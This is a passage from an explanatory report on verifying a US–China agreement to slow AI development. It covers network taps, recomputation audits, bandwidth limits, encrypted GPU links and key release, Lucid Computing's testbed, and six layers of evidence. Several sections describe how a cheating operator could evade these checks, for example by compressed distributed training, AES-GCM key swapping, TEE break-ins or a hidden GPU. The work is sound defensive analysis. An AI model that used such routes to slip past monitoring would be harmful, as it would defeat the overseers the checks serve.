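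The FlexHEG estimate dates from November 2024, and two years later nobody has publicly demonstrated the full system on a modern AI server. The estimate could still be right, because it covers engineering but not the time needed to find money and staff. This suggests that all of these estimates should be counted from the date the work is funded.

New chip features would take the longest to deploy. Nvidia expects to release Feynman, the generation after Rubin, in 2028. If designers started on a feature today, it would arrive in late 2028 at the earliest, and the GPUs already at the example site would still lack it. New firmware can reach installed chips within months, but only the chipmaker can sign it.

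Retrofits also differ in how long they take to install. The taps at the edge of the site go on a few fibres, so fitting them is a much smaller job than putting a new network card in every server. At 100 servers a day, technicians would need 250 days to fit cards in all 25,000.

Cankaya separates capturing evidence from evaluating it, so the operator could start recording before the auditing environment is finished. The taps would commit to the traffic now, and the computers that examine it could arrive a year later. The operator would have to store everything in the meantime, about 51,000 terabytes a year at 140 terabytes of answers a day.

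Networks are getting faster, so a tap that takes two years to develop has to handle the link speeds that will be in use when it is finished. Amodo Design targeted 400 Gb/s links in its hashing tests because suitable parts were on sale. Links four times as fast were already arriving in 2026, and the engineers found too little hardware available to hash traffic at that speed.

### Plan A and the state of the engineering

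The agreement in the blog post comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. The two governments first find the world's AI chips using customer records from Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. They then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.

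According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that this search could find 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave 3,000 of every 200,000 GPUs unaccounted for. Someone who gathered those 3,000 in one place could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 39 days.

Amodo Design is developing the taps and recomputation that Plan A relies on, and has graded the engineering in a status report. *Fides*, the independent software project, gives the number of workstreams as 17, but the grades in its summary add up to 18, so at least one total is wrong. The grades of individual workstreams are more informative. *Fides* and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* together give twelve of these grades, and they agree on the two workstreams that both mention.

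| Amodo's grade, as reported | Workstreams |
|---|---|
| Active | Recomputation algorithms; workarounds for inference that doesn't repeat exactly |
| Not started | New types of tap and bandwidth limits; reproducible inference software; reproducible network records; attacks on recomputation by a red team |
| Not on track | Security of the recomputation servers; reporting of results; installation of taps; physical security and audits; wardens against hidden signals |
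| Uncertain | Memory wipes |

The two active items are software that researchers can develop on rented GPUs. Most of the work that has stalled or not begun involves making a method secure against a hostile operator, which includes guarding the building and checking that a technician attached the tap to the right cable. Volunteers can't do much of this from home. *Fides* classes six of the 17 workstreams as purely physical, and its demonstration uses simulated records. In that simulation, one audit had roughly a 46% chance of catching a small amount of hidden training, and ten audits had a more than 99.7% chance.

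Bandwidth limits may be the easiest of the unstarted items. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry prompts and answers but not the gradients of a training run spread over many groups. The Verifier would need physical access but would not need to see the operator's code.

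Suppose each 256-GPU unit at the example site had a limit of 1 Gb/s, a little above the 0.77 Gb/s that its answers need. A full set of gradients for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take

10¹² × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or more than two hours. Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step, so the limit would make it hopelessly slow.

An operator determined to cheat would use a different training method, in which each unit works alone for a while and then sends a compressed update. If the operator compressed the update 100-fold and sent one after every 30 steps of ten seconds, the transfer would add only 80 seconds to every 300 seconds of training, so the limit would slow training by about a quarter. It is uncertain how well a leading model would learn under such strong compression, but progress in distributed training weakens the limit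 every year. A daily memory wipe would help by forcing each unit to start again from an approved model.

### Encrypted links

TEEs and taps interfere with each other. The encrypted links between newer Nvidia GPUs hide data from both an intruder with a probe and the Verifier's tap. The same problem arises at the edge of the site, where the gateway can hash only ciphertext if the hospital encrypts its patients' records for a confidential virtual machine.

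When traffic is encrypted, a tap can still measure how much data passes, when, and between which machines, so bandwidth limits work equally well. But nobody can recompute a job from ciphertext alone.

**Releasing the keys later.** In simplified form, the tap sees

c = E_K(n, m)

where m is the data, K the session key, n a number that changes with each message and c the ciphertext. The tap hashes c. If the Verifier challenges that hash, the Prover takes c, K and n to the auditing environment, which decrypts the data and recomputes the job. The Verifier never receives the key.

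Nvidia's GPUs currently delete their session keys when a job ends, so the company would have to change its firmware to keep them. Storage wouldn't be a problem. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on an H100, which at 32 bytes each comes to about 280 megabytes per session for 200,000 GPUs.

A dishonest Prover could also try to swap keys. With AES-GCM, someone who picks two keys in advance can construct a ciphertext that decrypts to a different message under each, although parts of both messages will be gibberish. The Prover could then do hidden work with one key and show the auditors the other. To prevent this, the Prover should hand over a hash of each key before the session starts. The Prover may still claim to have lost a key. Baker and colleagues observe that the parties could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and the same rule could cover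 missing keys.

Releasing the keys later would mean that a stolen tap on the compute network revealed much less, because any confidential samples it stored would be unreadable until the keys reached the auditing environment.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that an active tap at the edge can terminate TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, which makes the data readable there. This suits a company that serves its own models, because its customers already trust it with their prompts. It doesn't suit the hospital, because the operator would have to keep a readable copy of the hospital's records for later audits, and the hospital chose confidential computing so that the operator couldn't read them.

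There may be no suitable place to tap inside a rack. Data that one GPU encrypts for another stays encrypted in the switch between them, so even a switch that copied its traffic for the Verifier would supply only ciphertext. The operator could leave encryption off on these links. A company running its own models in its own guarded building would lose little by doing so and gain some speed, but a cloud company that has promised its customers confidential computing would be breaking that promise.

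An attested program in a TEE could create the session keys, publish their hashes, and release a key only to the auditing environment. The hospital would then have evidence that the operator couldn't read its data, and the Verifier could check the traffic.

An operator who broke into the TEE, as Chuang and colleagues did, could steal the keys and read the hospital's records. But the operator couldn't change the ciphertext that the tap had already hashed, or replace a key whose hash the Verifier already held. The break-in would therefore harm the hospital much more than the Verifier. This is a good use of a TEE in a treaty, since the evidence doesn't depend on the TEE being secure. The design needs the chipmaker's help, because the program would have to control keys that GPUs now handle internally.

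### Where each kind of hardware helps the other

Taps would make it harder to use a genuine GPU in one computer to attest to work done in another, as happened in the TEE.fail attack. If the Verifier sends its random number down a monitored cable and the server has no other connection, the server could forward the request to a distant GPU only over a cable that the Verifier also monitors. The Verifier can tell from the signature that a real GPU is at the end of the cable. Neither the taps nor the signature would reveal a ninth GPU hidden in the server, because that GPU could avoid signing anything and use only the links inside the case, so someone would have to open the server to find it.

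TEEs could also be used inside the auditing environment. Each side's computer could attest to the software it had loaded, so the other side would know that it was running the agreed checks. A physical attack on the memory would be much harder to carry out unseen, because guards would be watching three racks instead of 25,000 servers. The three sets of computers from different suppliers would still be necessary, because a state that controlled one manufacturer's keys could forge that manufacturer's attestation reports.

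Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, plans to test a combined system on two servers with eight H100s each. In its design:

1. An FPGA on a replaceable management board starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs readings of power use.
2. The TEEs in the CPU and GPUs attest to the software and the loaded model.
3. A programmable network card and a device that limits traffic record how much data enters and leaves, but not its contents.
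4. A separate computer in the cluster compares all this with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt.

The project is meant to last 18 months. The research institute that hosts the servers will choose the attacks without showing Lucid Computing its plan, and both organizations will publish the results even if the system fails. This independent testing may be more valuable than the design, because nearly every estimate of what such equipment can do comes from people who hope to build it.

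The design is less ambitious than Cankaya's. Its records of traffic volume can't support recomputation, although Lucid Computing intends to develop that separately. The company aims to estimate computation from power to within 10%, and at the example site an error of that size could hide 20,000 GPUs. It says the result won't be good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators.

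### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues combine hardware with evidence from people. They describe six "largely independent" layers and argue that a full version of any one could verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How ready it is | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Some versions are common | Suppliers, and replacement of insecure chips |
| Network taps | Not yet built or tested as a system | Secure installation and a trusted cluster for analysis |
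| Power meters and other sensors | Not yet built or tested as a system | A trusted cluster, and good predictions of power use |
| Whistleblowers | Ready to set up | How many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Used in earlier agreements | Whether staff can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | In use | Sources that a state may not want to reveal to others |

If the layers are independent, even mediocre ones can be effective together. For example, if each of the six layers has a 50% chance of missing a violation, the chance that all six miss it is only 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%. But if there is also a 10% chance of a shared flaw that defeats all six, the chance of missing the violation rises to about 11%. Finding any shared flaw would then matter far more than adding a seventh layer.

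Some approaches in the table have obvious shared weaknesses. Taps and sensors both rely on a trusted cluster for auditing, so a compromised cluster could undermine both. All the hardware may contain chips from the same few factories. Whistleblowing and interviews can both fail if the operator confides in only a dozen carefully chosen people.

Hardware checks and human sources share fewer weaknesses. The technician who installed a secret job knows about it even if the chip's attestation is forged, and a power meter still registers the job's power use if the technician stays loyal and says nothing. People can also make the hardware checks more effective. An anonymous tip naming one of the eight secret units could spare the Verifier months of random sampling. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can also expose a second site, which taps at the first would not detect.

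The personnel layers could start almost at once and serve as a stopgap while engineers work on the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly argues that a government can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access. However, a rival may be reluctant to grant that access, and a state that punishes whistleblowers could considerably weaken the personnel layers. Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain possible to circumvent the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems.

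### Who would have to cooperate

A determined operator could install taps on the few fibres at the edge of its site without asking Nvidia. Almost everything deeper inside the site requires Nvidia's cooperation, including copying data from a rack's switches, preserving session keys, and letting a network card read GPU memory in confidential mode. Nvidia has little reason to do this work for a treaty that doesn't exist, but Baker and colleagues suggest a commercial reason. If sellers could verify how foreign customers use exported chips, the US government might replace some of its bans with conditions, and American companies could sell more.

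Governments would have to provide inspectors, guards and legal powers. Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers critics who call this a surveillance state by arguing that governments have regulated goods such as eggs and milk in much the same way for decades. The comparison works for registration and factory visits, but less well for records of what people ask an AI model, which a government could misuse. To reduce that risk, Baker and colleagues would limit verification to uses of thousands of chips, keep the data confidential, and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

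In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that being able to see what a rival is doing doesn't give either state a reason to sign an agreement. In his view, a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. He cites the people who wrote the plan, who individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

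The authors can fairly answer that they were recommending a course of action, which can be good even if it is unlikely to be adopted. Good verification has also helped earlier agreements come about, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But Friedman is right that better taps won't persuade a government to make an agreement if it expects to win the race.

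The 48% estimate is also a reason to build the equipment early. Spread evenly over ten years, it is a risk of about 6% a year. If the two governments signed and then waited two years for working monitors, the agreement would have about a 12% chance of failing before the monitors arrived. The real risk would probably be higher, because without monitors each side would have to take the other's declarations largely on trust.
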